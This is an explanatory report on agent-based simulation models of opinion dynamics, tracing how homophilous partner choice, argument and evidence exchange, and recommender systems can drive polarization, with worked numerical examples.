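# How choosing like-minded partners drives polarization in agent-based models of belief exchange

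## The puzzle, the terms and the loop in outline

Agent-based models of belief exchange are computer simulations of people, called agents, who each hold a position on some question. The agents meet repeatedly, tell each other what they think or know, and revise their positions. Sociologists, physicists and computer scientists use these models to study how the opinions of a whole population arise from many small exchanges. In some of the models, a population that starts with mild differences, or with none, ends up as two opposed camps, although no agent dislikes another or tries to be different. The proposed cause is a feedback loop in which agents talk mostly to agents who already agree with them, these conversations make both agents more extreme, and the two camps then interact even less.

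### Agents, steps, runs and parameters

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) contrasts agent-based models of opinion, which track each individual, with macroscopic models, which track only the distribution of opinions across a population, much as a poll does. An agent-based model therefore works for three people as well as for thousands, and it can represent who heard what from whom, which the loop depends on. An agent's opinion, or belief (the two words mean the same here), is usually a single number, either a probability from 0 to 1 that some statement is true or a point on a scale from -1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favor).

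A step is the simulation's unit of time, and models differ in how much happens in one. In *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (Mäs and Flache, 2013), one step is a single meeting, after which one agent updates. The paper's example with 100 agents lasts 30,000 steps, so each agent updates about 300 times. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), every agent gets a partner at every step. Step counts from the two models are comparable only after conversion to updates per agent.

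A run is one complete simulation, from the starting opinions to the point where the program stops. Who meets whom depends partly on chance, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. A parameter is a setting that the modeler fixes before the run begins. Stein and colleagues varied two parameters. Homophily strength, h, sets how steeply the chance that two agents meet rises with their similarity. Communication capacity, k, is the largest number of pieces of evidence that one agent can pass to another in a meeting. The team ran each combination of h and k 1,000 times, enough to separate the effect of a setting from chance differences between runs.

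### Homophily

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word homophily in a 1954 study of how friendships formed in two communities, Hilltown and Craftown. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) defines it as the principle that contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people. Lazarsfeld and Merton distinguished status homophily, which is based on traits such as race, age, religion or occupation, from value homophily, which is based on attitudes and beliefs. The models in this report mostly concern value homophily, usually on a single belief.

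Some contact between similar people happens without any preference for similarity. If 80 percent of a town holds one view, about 80 percent of a resident's acquaintances will hold it even if the resident chooses them at random. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily and any excess over it inbreeding homophily. The excess can be large. In a US national survey they cite, only 8 percent of adults who named at least two confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the share expected from random choice. They warn against attributing the excess to personal preference alone, because workplaces, clubs and correlated traits also produce it.

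The same caution applies to the simulations. At h = 0 agents choose partners at random and only baseline homophily remains; a higher h adds homophily above that baseline. The cause of this excess is left open, and could be a preference for agreeable company or a social media feed that ranks posts by similarity. h also doesn't determine how agents treat what they hear. A model can have agents favor like-minded partners without finding them more convincing, or the reverse.

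### Clustering, extremity, polarization and echo chambers

Writers on this subject often use "polarization" to mean several different things. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) separates these meanings, and an example with ten agents on the scale from -1 to +1 is enough to show why the distinction is needed.

Suppose five agents sit at -0.2 and five at +0.2. This is clustering, which the review calls fragmentation. Agents agree within each group and the two groups differ, but everyone is moderate. If all ten agents sit at +1 instead, extremity, the distance from the neutral point, is at its maximum, but everyone agrees. Psychologists have long used "group polarization" for movement toward this sort of outcome, in which a whole discussion group shifts further in the direction it already leaned, and the phrase has caused much confusion.

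From here on, polarization means that a population splits into two camps over time. Mäs and Flache call this bi-polarization and define it as the development of increasingly antagonistic groups, in which the differences between the groups grow and the positions between the extremes become empty. For example, ten agents have polarized if they start near zero and finish with five at -0.9 and five at +0.9. Researchers agree that polarization is greatest when two equal groups are at opposite ends of the scale, but they have no agreed measure for the cases in between.

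People are in an echo chamber when they mostly hear opinions close to their own. Starnini and colleagues identify echo chambers by a high correlation between a person's opinion and the average opinion of the people that person listens to. The five moderates at -0.2 are in an echo chamber if they hear only each other. Two camps at -0.9 and +0.9 are highly polarized, but they contain no echo chamber if their members choose partners at random. A network split into separate communities also has no echo chambers if opinions within each community are mixed. Evidence that people mostly hear their own side therefore doesn't show that they are moving apart, though the loop, if it operates, would connect the two.

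### Why averaging ends in agreement

The early models made polarization look very hard to explain. In 1956 the social psychologist John French proposed one of the first agent-based models of opinion, and in 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a more general version. French wanted to measure social power, meaning how far one person can move a group. DeGroot wanted a procedure by which experts could merge their probability estimates. Both used averaging: at every step, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the agents it listens to. In symbols,

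xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion at step t and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Proskurnikov and Tempo illustrate French's model with three agents in a row. Agents 1 and 3 each give half their weight to themselves and half to agent 2, so they never hear each other directly. Agent 2 gives a third to each of the three. With starting opinions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 (chosen here for easy arithmetic), the model runs as follows.

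| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The gap between agents 1 and 3 halves at every step, even though they communicate only through agent 2. All three opinions approach 0.6, slightly above the plain average of the starting opinions, 0.57. For these weights, the sum 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ stays at 4.2, so once the opinions are equal, seven times the shared opinion must be 4.2. The starting opinions of agents 1, 2 and 3 therefore count for 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 of the outcome. Agent 2's larger share is its social power in French's sense, and it comes entirely from its position in the middle.

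The agreement does not depend on these particular numbers. French stated, without proof, conditions for consensus, which the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved. If every agent gives its own opinion at least some weight, opinions eventually settle. They settle on one shared value, whatever the starting opinions, if and only if at least one agent can influence all the others, directly or through a chain of intermediaries.

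Consensus fails only if two or more agents or groups are closed to everyone outside. If agents 1 and 3 in the example ignore everyone else while agent 2 keeps averaging all three, agent 1 stays at 0.9, agent 3 stays at 0, and agent 2 drifts to 0.45, halfway between them. If only agent 1 stopped listening, the other two would end up at 0.9 with it.

### Abelson's question

The psychologist Robert Abelson got the same result from a version of the model in which opinions change continuously. Studies of real communities, however, kept finding opinion divided into two opposed blocs. In 1964 he asked "what on earth one must assume" to get that two-peaked pattern out of a model. His question is now known as the community cleavage problem or Abelson's diversity puzzle. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked a related question, which was why differences do not all disappear if interaction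 makes people more alike. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) starts from Axelrod's question.

Closed groups are a possible but weak answer. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018), social networks are usually densely connected, although some may contain radical groups that outside influence does not reach. Mäs and Flache add that studies have found growing conflicts of opinion even in small groups, where no faction can avoid the rest.

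In the example with two closed agents, the disagreement survived but did not grow. Complete separation can preserve a gap but not widen it. Averaging cannot make anyone more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start, because an average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it. The same limit holds for bounded-confidence models, in which agents average only with partners whose opinions are close to their own. These models produce clusters that stop moving once they have formed. Explaining Abelson's two blocs requires an account of how differences grow, as well as an answer to Axelrod's question of why they last.

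One way to make them grow is negative influence, the assumption that people move away from those they dislike or disagree with. It produces two camps in simulations, but Mäs and Flache found the experimental evidence for it mixed and often open to other interpretations. They looked for an explanation in which all influence is positive and arrived at the loop.

### The four links

The loop has four links, and the last leads back into the first:

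1. Agents with similar beliefs meet more often than agents with dissimilar ones.
2. When they meet, they mostly pass on arguments or evidence for the side they both favor.
3. Each becomes more extreme as a result.
4. The two sides are now less similar, so they meet less.

Mäs and Flache describe this process for arguments, and Stein and colleagues describe it for signals. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to one of two answers and has a known chance of being right. An example with four agents illustrates the process. Two agents each hold one signal for "yes" with a 0.7 chance of being right, so each puts the probability of "yes" at 0.7. The other two each hold an equally good signal for "no", so each puts the probability of "yes" at 0.3. All four signals come from separate observations.

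Each agent first meets its like-minded partner and receives that partner's signal. If agents averaged their beliefs, nothing would change, because the average of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7. But an agent that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, now has two independent reasons for "yes", and its belief rises to (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.84. The beliefs of agents leaning towards "no" fall to about 0.16. In this third link of the loop, agreement itself makes agents more extreme, which does not happen in the models of French and DeGroot.

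The fourth link follows by arithmetic. Stein and colleagues score the similarity of two agents as 1 minus the distance between their beliefs. The score for agents on opposite sides has dropped from 0.60 to 0.31, while the score for like-minded agents is still 1. If the chance of choosing a partner is proportional to similarity, an agent's chance of choosing the one like-minded partner among the three other agents rises from 45 percent to 62 percent. Random choice would give 33 percent.

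The four agents ended up with different beliefs because of whom they met first. This doesn't require stubbornness or bad reasoning. If all four had heard all four signals, two pointing each way and equally good, each would have ended at 0.5.

The example also shows how easily the loop can stall. After one exchange, the like-minded partners hold the same two signals and have no new evidence to exchange. The second link needs supporting evidence that like-minded agents do not already share, and a model with too little of it will not polarize, however strong the homophily. In Stein and colleagues' model, this link strengthens during the run because agents pass on evidence for each side in proportion to their own belief, so an agent that grows more confident also sends a more one-sided selection.

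The first link can fail as well. Mäs and Flache note that occasional meetings across the divide may be enough to prevent a split, because an agent that hears a counterargument becomes more moderate and then carries the counterargument back to its own side. Whether the loop still produces a split depends on how strong homophily is, and Mäs and Flache built their formal model partly because verbal reasoning could not show how strong it has to be. The fourth link is absent from any model that fixes in advance who talks to whom. Opinions may still move apart in such a model, but the growing distance does not affect the choice of partners, so there is no loop.

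A model must therefore include all four links before its split can be attributed to the loop. A test of the theory in people must check whether they seek out those who share their belief more than chance and circumstance would produce, and whether like-minded people give each other reasons that are both supportive and new. It must also check whether hearing such reasons makes people more extreme, and whether the greater distance then reduces contact with the other side. Finding two camps does not establish any of these links, because negative influence can also produce two camps.

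## Deciding what agents pass to one another

A modeler first has to decide what one agent gives another when they meet: an opinion (a bare position on the scale), an argument for or against that position, or a piece of evidence. This decision determines much of the outcome. Under some choices, agreement cannot make agents more extreme, so the third link of the loop is missing no matter how agents pick their partners.

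Starnini and colleagues distinguish update rules based on assimilation from those based on directional updating. Under assimilation, which includes averaging, an agent moves toward the position it hears. Under directional updating, a message in favor makes an agent more favorable, even if the agent was already more favorable than the sender. An agent that hears its own opinion from someone else therefore stays where it is under assimilation but becomes more extreme under directional updating, which gives a quick way to tell the two apart. They place argument exchange and Bayesian-like learning in the directional group.

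Some modelers apply directional updating to opinions without representing the reasons behind them. Their agents become more extreme through agreement, but only because the modelers assumed they would. Modelers who represent arguments and evidence try to derive this effect from what the agents know.

### Opinions and the limits of averaging

The rule that averaging never widens the range of opinions has a short proof. Let M be the highest opinion in the population at step t. In the models of French and DeGroot, agent i's next opinion is

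xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) ≤ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ M = M.

The inequality holds because no opinion exceeds M and no weight is negative, and the last step holds because each agent's weights add up to 1. The same argument with the lowest opinion, m, gives xᵢ(t+1) ≥ m. So the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls.

The proof does not depend on where the weights come from. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, write the averaging model in a general form whose weights can change with time or with the agents' opinions. The inequality still holds at every step. Homophily only changes which agents receive weight, so however strong it is, averaging agents stay within the range of opinions in which they started.

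A single agent can still become more extreme. If agents at 0.6 and 0.8 both move to the midpoint, the first moves away from the center of the scale and the second moves toward it. With unequal weights, a whole population can follow its most extreme member. If a run starts with opinions spread over the entire scale, the modeler should therefore check whether the final camps are just the original extremists and their followers. Starting everyone near the middle rules this out, because averaging agents can then never reach the ends.

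### Ignoring anyone too far away

The two standard bounded-confidence models, in which agents average only with those close to them, differ in how many agents interact at once.

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, which Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001) describe in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step. If their opinions x and x′ differ by less than a threshold d, both move:

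x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′).

The parameter μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far two agents move toward each other's opinions. With d = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, agents at 0.5 and 0.6 both move to 0.55, while agents at 0.3 and 0.6 keep their opinions because the gap between them is larger than d.

Weisbuch and colleagues started their simulations with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the threshold d was above 0.3, everyone ended in one cluster at the average starting opinion. Below that, the number of clusters was roughly 1/(2d), rounded down, so a threshold of 0.2 gives two clusters and 0.1 gives five. Two clusters typically settle near 0.33 and 0.66, well short of either end.

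Clusters form because small irregularities in the distribution of opinions grow. Agents move toward nearby opinions that are slightly more common, so the peaks rise and the gaps between them empty. At the start, a chain of intermediate opinions connects any two agents. Once a gap wider than d opens, the chain breaks and the clusters on either side no longer influence each other.

In the Hegselmann-Krause model all agents update at once. Each takes the plain average of every opinion within a distance ε of its own, including its own:

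xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε.

Hegselmann and Krause ran this rule with 625 agents and random starting opinions between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. With ε = 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and with ε = 0.25 they reached consensus. All three runs settled in fewer than 15 rounds.

The two camps form as agents move inward. An agent near 0 has neighbors on only one side, so its average lies closer to the center than its own opinion, and the range of opinions shrinks from the first round. Agents cluster near the edges of the shrinking range. Others from the thinly populated areas nearby move toward these clusters until a gap wider than ε opens between the two halves, and in this model such a gap never closes.

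By the definition used here, the two-camp outcome is clustering, although Hegselmann and Krause call it "polarisation". The middle of the scale empties, but the outermost agents become more moderate, and the distance between the camps stays fixed once they have formed. The outcome is still clustering when confidence is lopsided. If agents accept opinions further to their right than to their left, the largest camp can form near the right-hand end of the scale, but some agents held opinions there from the start.

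The clusters are also fragile. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 192 agents with a threshold of 0.2 and 8 with a threshold of 0.4. Two clusters formed near 0.35 and 0.75, but the eight agents with the higher threshold were influenced by both and slowly drew them together, until the whole population merged after about 60 interactions per agent. Mäs and Flache show that rare random contact between clusters has the same effect.

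### Axelrod's culture model

Robert Axelrod's model of culture, from *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), is another well-known case in which homophily keeps groups apart, and Axelrod also used the word polarization. Agents in the model occupy fixed sites. Each agent has a list of cultural features, such as language or style of dress, and each feature takes one of several traits. At each step the program picks an agent and one of its neighbors at random. The agent then copies one of the neighbor's differing traits with a probability equal to the share of features on which the two match.

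With five features and ten traits per feature, a five-digit number can represent a culture. Agents 34946 and 54064 match only on the second digit, so the chance that one copies from the other is 20 percent. Agents that match on no digit never influence each other. A run therefore stops when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different. This is an absorbing state, one that the simulation cannot leave.

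The online tutorial *Model 10* rebuilds the program and includes a run on a 10-by-10 grid. After 100,000 steps, 97 agents shared the culture 02696, and the other three, along one edge, shared 86932. The two cultures differ in every digit, so the boundary between them is permanent.

Axelrod used "global polarization" to mean "stable regions of differing culture". *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (Flache and Macy, 2011) calls the same outcome global diversity, which is a clearer name. The traits in Axelrod's model are unordered labels, so an agent cannot come to hold one more strongly, and 86932 is not the opposite of 02696. The model therefore suggests why some differences last, which was Axelrod's question, but it does not produce the outcome Abelson asked about, in which two camps move toward opposite ends of a scale.

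### Arguments

Experiments on group discussion gave modelers a reason to look beyond averaging. According to the textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, published by Macmillan, groups sometimes reach decisions more extreme than any member's initial rating, which averaging cannot produce, as the proof above shows. The chapter cites a 1986 review by the psychologist Daniel Isenberg in support of two lasting explanations. One is that members hear new persuasive arguments, and the other is that they adjust their positions after seeing where others stand, which is called social comparison.

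The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the first explanation into persuasive argument theory. Pedraza, Saintier and colleagues (2024) summarize its assumptions in *Analytical insights from a model of opinion formation*. A culture has a finite stock of arguments on an issue, and each person considers only some of them. The balance of arguments for and against, among those a person considers, determines the direction and strength of that person's opinion. In a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments members can offer support that leaning, and some of those are new to the listeners.

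Psychologists disagreed about whether this was the whole explanation. Burnstein and Vinokur argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that it was sufficient. Their critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron held that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier.

When a group is made up of two opposed halves, social comparison implies that discussion should widen the gap between them, while persuasive argument theory implies that discussion should narrow it, because each half hears the other's reasons. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap narrowed sharply. The usual shift toward a more extreme position also appeared but was much smaller. This result favors the exchange of arguments over social comparison. It also shows that the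 exchange alone does not split a population, since opposed halves that talk to each other converge.

Mäs and Flache therefore combined the theory with homophily. *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2021) describes the result as biased argument pools, in which each camp circulates its own selection of the available arguments. Agents in both models accept arguments from either side equally readily, so biased processing does not contribute to the polarization.

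Whether a new argument makes an agent more extreme depends on how the model converts arguments into an opinion. Suppose two residents favor a new bypass, each with three arguments for it and one against. In Mäs and Flache's model, an opinion is the average of the arguments an agent considers relevant, with +1 for each supporting argument and -1 for each opposing one, so both residents start at +0.5. If they share all their arguments and forget none, their new opinions depend on how much their arguments overlap.

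| Overlap before the conversation | For | Against | Average | For minus against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four reasons are the same | 3 | 1 | +0.50 | 2 |
| They share the objection and one supporting reason | 5 | 1 | +0.67 | 4 |
| They share nothing | 6 | 2 | +0.50 | 4 |

If an opinion is an average, new arguments make it more extreme only if they are more one-sided than the arguments the agent already holds. This happens in the second row, where the residents share their only objection. If an opinion is a running total, as in the last column, any new set of mostly supporting arguments makes it more extreme.

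In Pedraza and colleagues' model, agents forget old arguments as they learn new ones. Every agent holds the same number of arguments, and when it hears from a partner, it replaces one of its own, chosen at random, with a copy of one of the partner's. Let a be the share of the agent's arguments that support the position and b the partner's share. The agent swaps an opposing argument for a supporting one with probability (1 − a)b, and makes the reverse swap with probability a(1 − b). These probabilities are equal when a and b are equal, so two like-minded agents are as likely to moderate each other as to make each other more extreme. The same is true under Banisch and Olbrich's rule, in which the receiver replaces its belief about one randomly chosen fact with the sender's belief.

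These rules therefore resemble averaging in their expected effect but differ from it through chance. A few swaps in the same direction can carry an agent beyond every opinion in the starting population. An agent that has lost its last counterargument can get one back only from an agent that still has one, and strong homophily makes such meetings rare. In simulations by Pedraza and colleagues, with 1,000 agents holding five arguments each, most agents ended up neutral when the homophily exponent (their counterpart of h) was 1, and most became extreme when it was 3. Without homophily, their equations produce an opinion distribution with a single peak.

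This rule does not change the average share of supporting arguments in the population. The model can split a population, but because of this, on average it doesn't reproduce the shift that Burnstein and Vinokur set out to explain, in which a whole group moves further in the direction it already leaned. Reproducing that shift requires a rule under which new supporting arguments outweigh the ones an agent loses.

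### Evidence

A model in which agents exchange signals adds a fact for them to discover, namely which of two answers, A or B, is true. This makes it better suited to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a drug works, than to questions of taste. Such models are uncommon. Stein and colleagues know of only one other line of work that represents individual pieces of evidence, and note that most related models average beliefs.

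Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. If an agent believes A with probability p, its odds on A are p/(1 − p). A signal of quality q that points to A multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), and one that points to B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds ± ln(q/(1 − q)),

with a plus sign for a signal that points to A and a minus sign for one that points to B. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a belief of 0.5. A signal of a given quality always adds or subtracts the same amount, whatever the agent already believes, so this is a form of directional updating.

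The average signal in Stein and colleagues' model has a quality of 0.59, or log-odds of ln(0.59/0.41), about 0.36. Suppose two agents each start at 0.5 and each receive a separate signal of this quality that points to A. Both now believe A at 0.59. The next table shows what can happen when they meet, including two cases in which they instead hold the same signal.

| What the agents do | Log-odds of each | Belief in A |
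|---|---|---|
| Average their beliefs | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Pool two separate signals | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Hold the same signal and count it once | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Hold the same signal and count it twice | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The rise to 0.67 in the second row is justified. Two independent signals of quality 0.59 are both right 34.8 percent of the time (0.59 × 0.59) and both wrong 16.8 percent of the time (0.41 × 0.41). They therefore agree in 51.6 percent of cases and are right in about 67 percent of those. Agreement between independent observers is informative, and averaging discards that information.

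The two rules also give different results when an agent meets someone who holds the same belief less strongly. Suppose an agent at 0.67 meets a third agent, who believes A at 0.59 because of another separate signal. Averaging lowers the first agent's belief to 0.63, while adding the new signal raises it to 0.75. An experimenter could use such encounters to test which rule describes people better.

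How extreme agents' beliefs can become depends on how many separate signals there are. Ten signals of quality 0.59 that all point to A justify a belief of about 0.97 in A. But two agents that hold exactly the same signals hold the same belief, so two camps can keep disagreeing only while some signals do not pass between them.

### Counting the same signal twice

The calculation fails if the two agents hold the same signal, for instance because both read the same news report. Their agreement then adds no information, since they would have agreed whether the report was right or wrong. The correct probability for A is still 0.59, but agents that count the report twice raise it to 0.67 and are right only 59 percent of the time.

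Repetition makes the error worse. If the program adds the signal again at each meeting, one weak report counted ten times yields a belief of about 0.97. Two groups that started from opposite reports could then drift to opposite ends of the scale without exchanging any new evidence. Their extreme beliefs would come from a counting error, even though the simulation would appear to show the loop at work.

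Stein and colleagues prevent this by storing the set of signals that each agent holds and updating only on signals that are new to it. The method works only if the program can tell signals apart. They draw signal qualities from a continuous distribution, so two separate signals are almost never identical. If a modeler gave every signal a quality of 0.59 and stored only its direction and quality, the program would wrongly treat separate signals as one, and like-minded agents would never move beyond 0.59. Giving every signal its own label avoids both errors.

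Double counting is harder to spot when agents report beliefs and their partners treat those beliefs as fresh evidence. Suppose the two agents have pooled their signals and each believes A at 0.67. If each now treats the other's belief as an independent signal of quality 0.67, both move to 0.81, which would be correct if there were four separate signals rather than two. The receiver cannot tell which signals went into a reported belief, so it cannot subtract the ones it already holds.

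People may not be as careful as Stein and colleagues' agents. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, proposed that part of the shift in attitudes during group discussions comes from members stating their attitudes repeatedly, and two studies supported the idea. If that is right, contact between like-minded people can make them more extreme even after they have run out of new reasons. A modeler can include this effect as a separate rule with its own parameter, then switch the rule off to see whether the population still splits.

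## Setting how agents choose partners

After deciding what agents exchange, a modeler must write a partner-selection rule, which determines whom each agent hears at each step. The first and fourth links of the loop depend on this rule because both concern who meets whom.

### The standard rule

In the model by Stein and colleagues, the chance that agent i hears agent j is

pᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼʰ / Σₘ sᵢₘʰ.

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of agents i and j (1 minus the gap between their beliefs), and the sum covers every agent that i could hear. Homophily strength, h, ranges from 0 to 10 in the simulations.

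Suppose an agent at 0.8 can hear three others, at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The table gives its chance of hearing each.

| h | Agent at 0.9 (similarity 0.9) | Agent at 0.5 (similarity 0.7) | Agent at 0.2 (similarity 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 92% | 7% | 0.03% |

At h = 10, the agent hears the one at 0.2 about once in 3,600 meetings. The rule excludes a partner only if the two beliefs differ by 1, so agents with very different beliefs can still meet on rare occasions.

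These chances depend on who else is available. If the agent at 0.9 leaves, the agent at 0.5 becomes the closest match, and at h = 4 its chance rises from 26 to 90 percent, although its similarity to the choosing agent has not changed. The chances also depend on the size of each side. If the agent at 0.8 chooses among 99 others at h = 4, with 49 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.2, about 4 percent of its meetings are with the other side. With 9 at 0.9 and 90 at 0.2, the figure is 28 percent. Members of a small minority therefore still meet the majority regularly under a rule that would keep two equal camps almost entirely apart.

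The rule is also asymmetric. In the three-partner example at h = 4, the agent at 0.8 picks the agent at 0.2 in 3 percent of its meetings, while the agent at 0.2, which has no close match, picks the agent at 0.8 in 9 percent of its own. In Stein and colleagues' model the receiver picks whom to hear, so an isolated agent hears the others more often than they hear it. In some other models the sender picks the audience, which reverses the imbalance.

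Because of the fourth link, a given h separates the two sides more strongly as a run goes on. At h = 4, with the sides at 0.59 and 0.41, an agent is 2.2 times as likely to pick someone with its own belief as someone with the opposite one. Once the sides reach 0.9 and 0.1, it is 625 times as likely. The value of h alone therefore does not determine how segregated a simulated population is. The share of meetings between the two sides is more informative, and a modeler can measure it during the run.

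Stein and colleagues cite research showing that homophily is strong, but none that supports this particular curve. The curve is practical because one parameter covers everything from random choice to almost complete separation.

### Cut-offs, distance rules and feeds

A hard cut-off, as in the bounded-confidence models, is simpler still. It makes the models easy to analyze, although real tolerance is unlikely to end at an exact point. In most of these models, the cut-off limits influence but not contact, so agents with distant beliefs still meet without changing each other's beliefs. This distinction matters when comparing a model with data, because a record of who met whom doesn't show who influenced whom.

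Physicists often use a distance rule instead, in which the chance that two agents meet is inversely proportional to a power of the distance between their opinions. For the distances in the example above (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), the distance rule with an exponent of 3 gives chances of 96, 4 and 0.4 percent, while the standard rule with h = 3 gives 64, 30 and 6 percent. The same exponent therefore produces much stronger homophily under the distance rule.

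The distance rule also depends only on the ratios between distances. If all opinions moved ten times closer together, an agent's chances of choosing each partner would stay the same under the distance rule but become nearly equal under the standard rule. An agent under the distance rule can therefore be very selective among people whose opinions barely differ. A ranking algorithm might sort users this finely, but a person choosing whom to talk to at work probably would not.

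In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) combined a distance rule with a cut-off to represent a social media feed that favors similar users. Each of 500 agents picked a partner by the distance rule, with exponent γ, and the two moved to the midpoint of their opinions if the gap was within the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.35 and random choice (γ = 0), all agents ended in one cluster. More clusters appeared once γ reached 1.3.

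With a cut-off of 1, which excludes nobody, many clusters coexisted for a long time before the population agreed, as it always did. At a cut-off of 0.4, the time to settle grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.5 made it about 20 times longer. Sîrbu and colleagues point out that a real population might never reach an agreement that takes so long to form. Because their agents average their opinions, even the runs that ended in several groups show clustering rather than polarization, despite the paper's title.

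### Networks that stay fixed and networks that change

Under all of these rules, an agent can meet anyone in the population. In real life, people mostly interact with relatives, colleagues and neighbors, whom they did not choose for their opinions and cannot easily drop. This is the main argument for placing agents on a fixed network.

Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, generate networks with two separate settings: the share of ties that stay inside a community, and the chance that an agent holds its community's opinion instead of a random one. A network can therefore have tight communities with mixed opinions, or communities that each share one opinion but have many ties between them. As long as the ties stay fixed, though, the fourth link is missing.

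Agents can split into groups with different opinions when they are able to replace their ties. In Holme and Newman's *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, the program picks one agent at each step. With probability φ, the agent moves one of its ties to a random agent that shares its opinion. Otherwise, it copies the opinion of a random neighbor. Every run ends with no ties between agents who disagree, and φ determines how large the groups are. With an average of four ties per agent and ten agents per opinion at the start, the population breaks into many small groups when φ is above about 0.46. Below that value, most agents end up in one large group with a single opinion.

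As in Axelrod's model, opinions are unordered labels, so agents cannot become extreme. The model still shows that disagreement survives if agents change their contacts fast enough compared with their opinions. A small change in the relative speed of the two can change the outcome for the whole population.

*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a version closer to social media, with 100 users and 400 follower ties. Each user sees the ten latest messages from the accounts it follows and shifts its opinion toward those within a cut-off distance of it. With a set probability, the user also unfollows someone who posted a message outside the cut-off and follows someone else. When users could only influence each other, the network did not change, but opinions could separate after a long time. When they could only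 unfollow, opinions did not change and the network took very long to split. With both, separate groups formed much faster.

The team also tried three ways of choosing the new contact: a random account, the original author of a reposted message, or a recommended account that had recently posted agreeable messages. All three produced a similar number of groups, with similar differences between them, but the groups formed more than twice as fast with recommended accounts. Dropping people who disagreed was the decisive step. Sasahara and colleagues call the outcome polarization but state that the groups need not be at the extremes, so it is clustering in the sense used here.

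### Recommended contacts

Many platforms suggest new contacts based on existing ties rather than opinions, but this can also polarize opinions. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization*, found that linking users who already share many contacts increases polarization because it produces well-defined communities. When they simulated populations in which some agents move toward people from the other group after contact and others move away, linking users with few contacts in common made opinions more moderate.

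*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) compares two ways of choosing new contacts in a model where agents copy opinions and replace ties. Agents that could connect to anyone who shared their opinion typically ended up in two disconnected groups. When agents chose from friends of friends, the network broke into many smaller pieces and the final polarization was higher.

To isolate the effect of a recommender, Cinus and colleagues simulated networks of 400 agents with and without one, 500 times for each setting. Each recommended tie replaced one of the agent's existing ties at random, so the total number of ties stayed constant. They measured echo chambers by the correlation between agents' opinions and the opinions they hear.

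Every recommender strengthened echo chambers in networks where most agents shared their community's opinion but many ties still ran between communities. In networks that had already split, the effect was negligible. Some recommenders weakened echo chambers there because they suggested distant agents, which mixed the communities. The results held both for agents that averaged opinions within a cut-off and for agents that exchanged evidence.

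The increases were often small. One of the recommenders, Personalized PageRank, ranks candidates by how often a random walk along the ties reaches them. In a strongly homophilous network that had not yet split, it raised the correlation by 0.02 among agents that exchanged evidence and by 0.08 among agents that averaged. When Cinus and colleagues made agents more likely to drop a contact the more they disagreed, the increases grew to 0.42 and 0.76, respectively. This agrees with Sasahara and colleagues' finding that unfollowing matters more than how a user finds a replacement.

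The results also depend on the measure used. Cinus and colleagues calculated a second score, which is high when a random walk along the ties rarely crosses from one side to the other. Personalized PageRank raised this score by 0.13 in the same network under both opinion models. A recommender based only on immediate neighbors generally lowered it slightly, even though it too had strengthened echo chambers.

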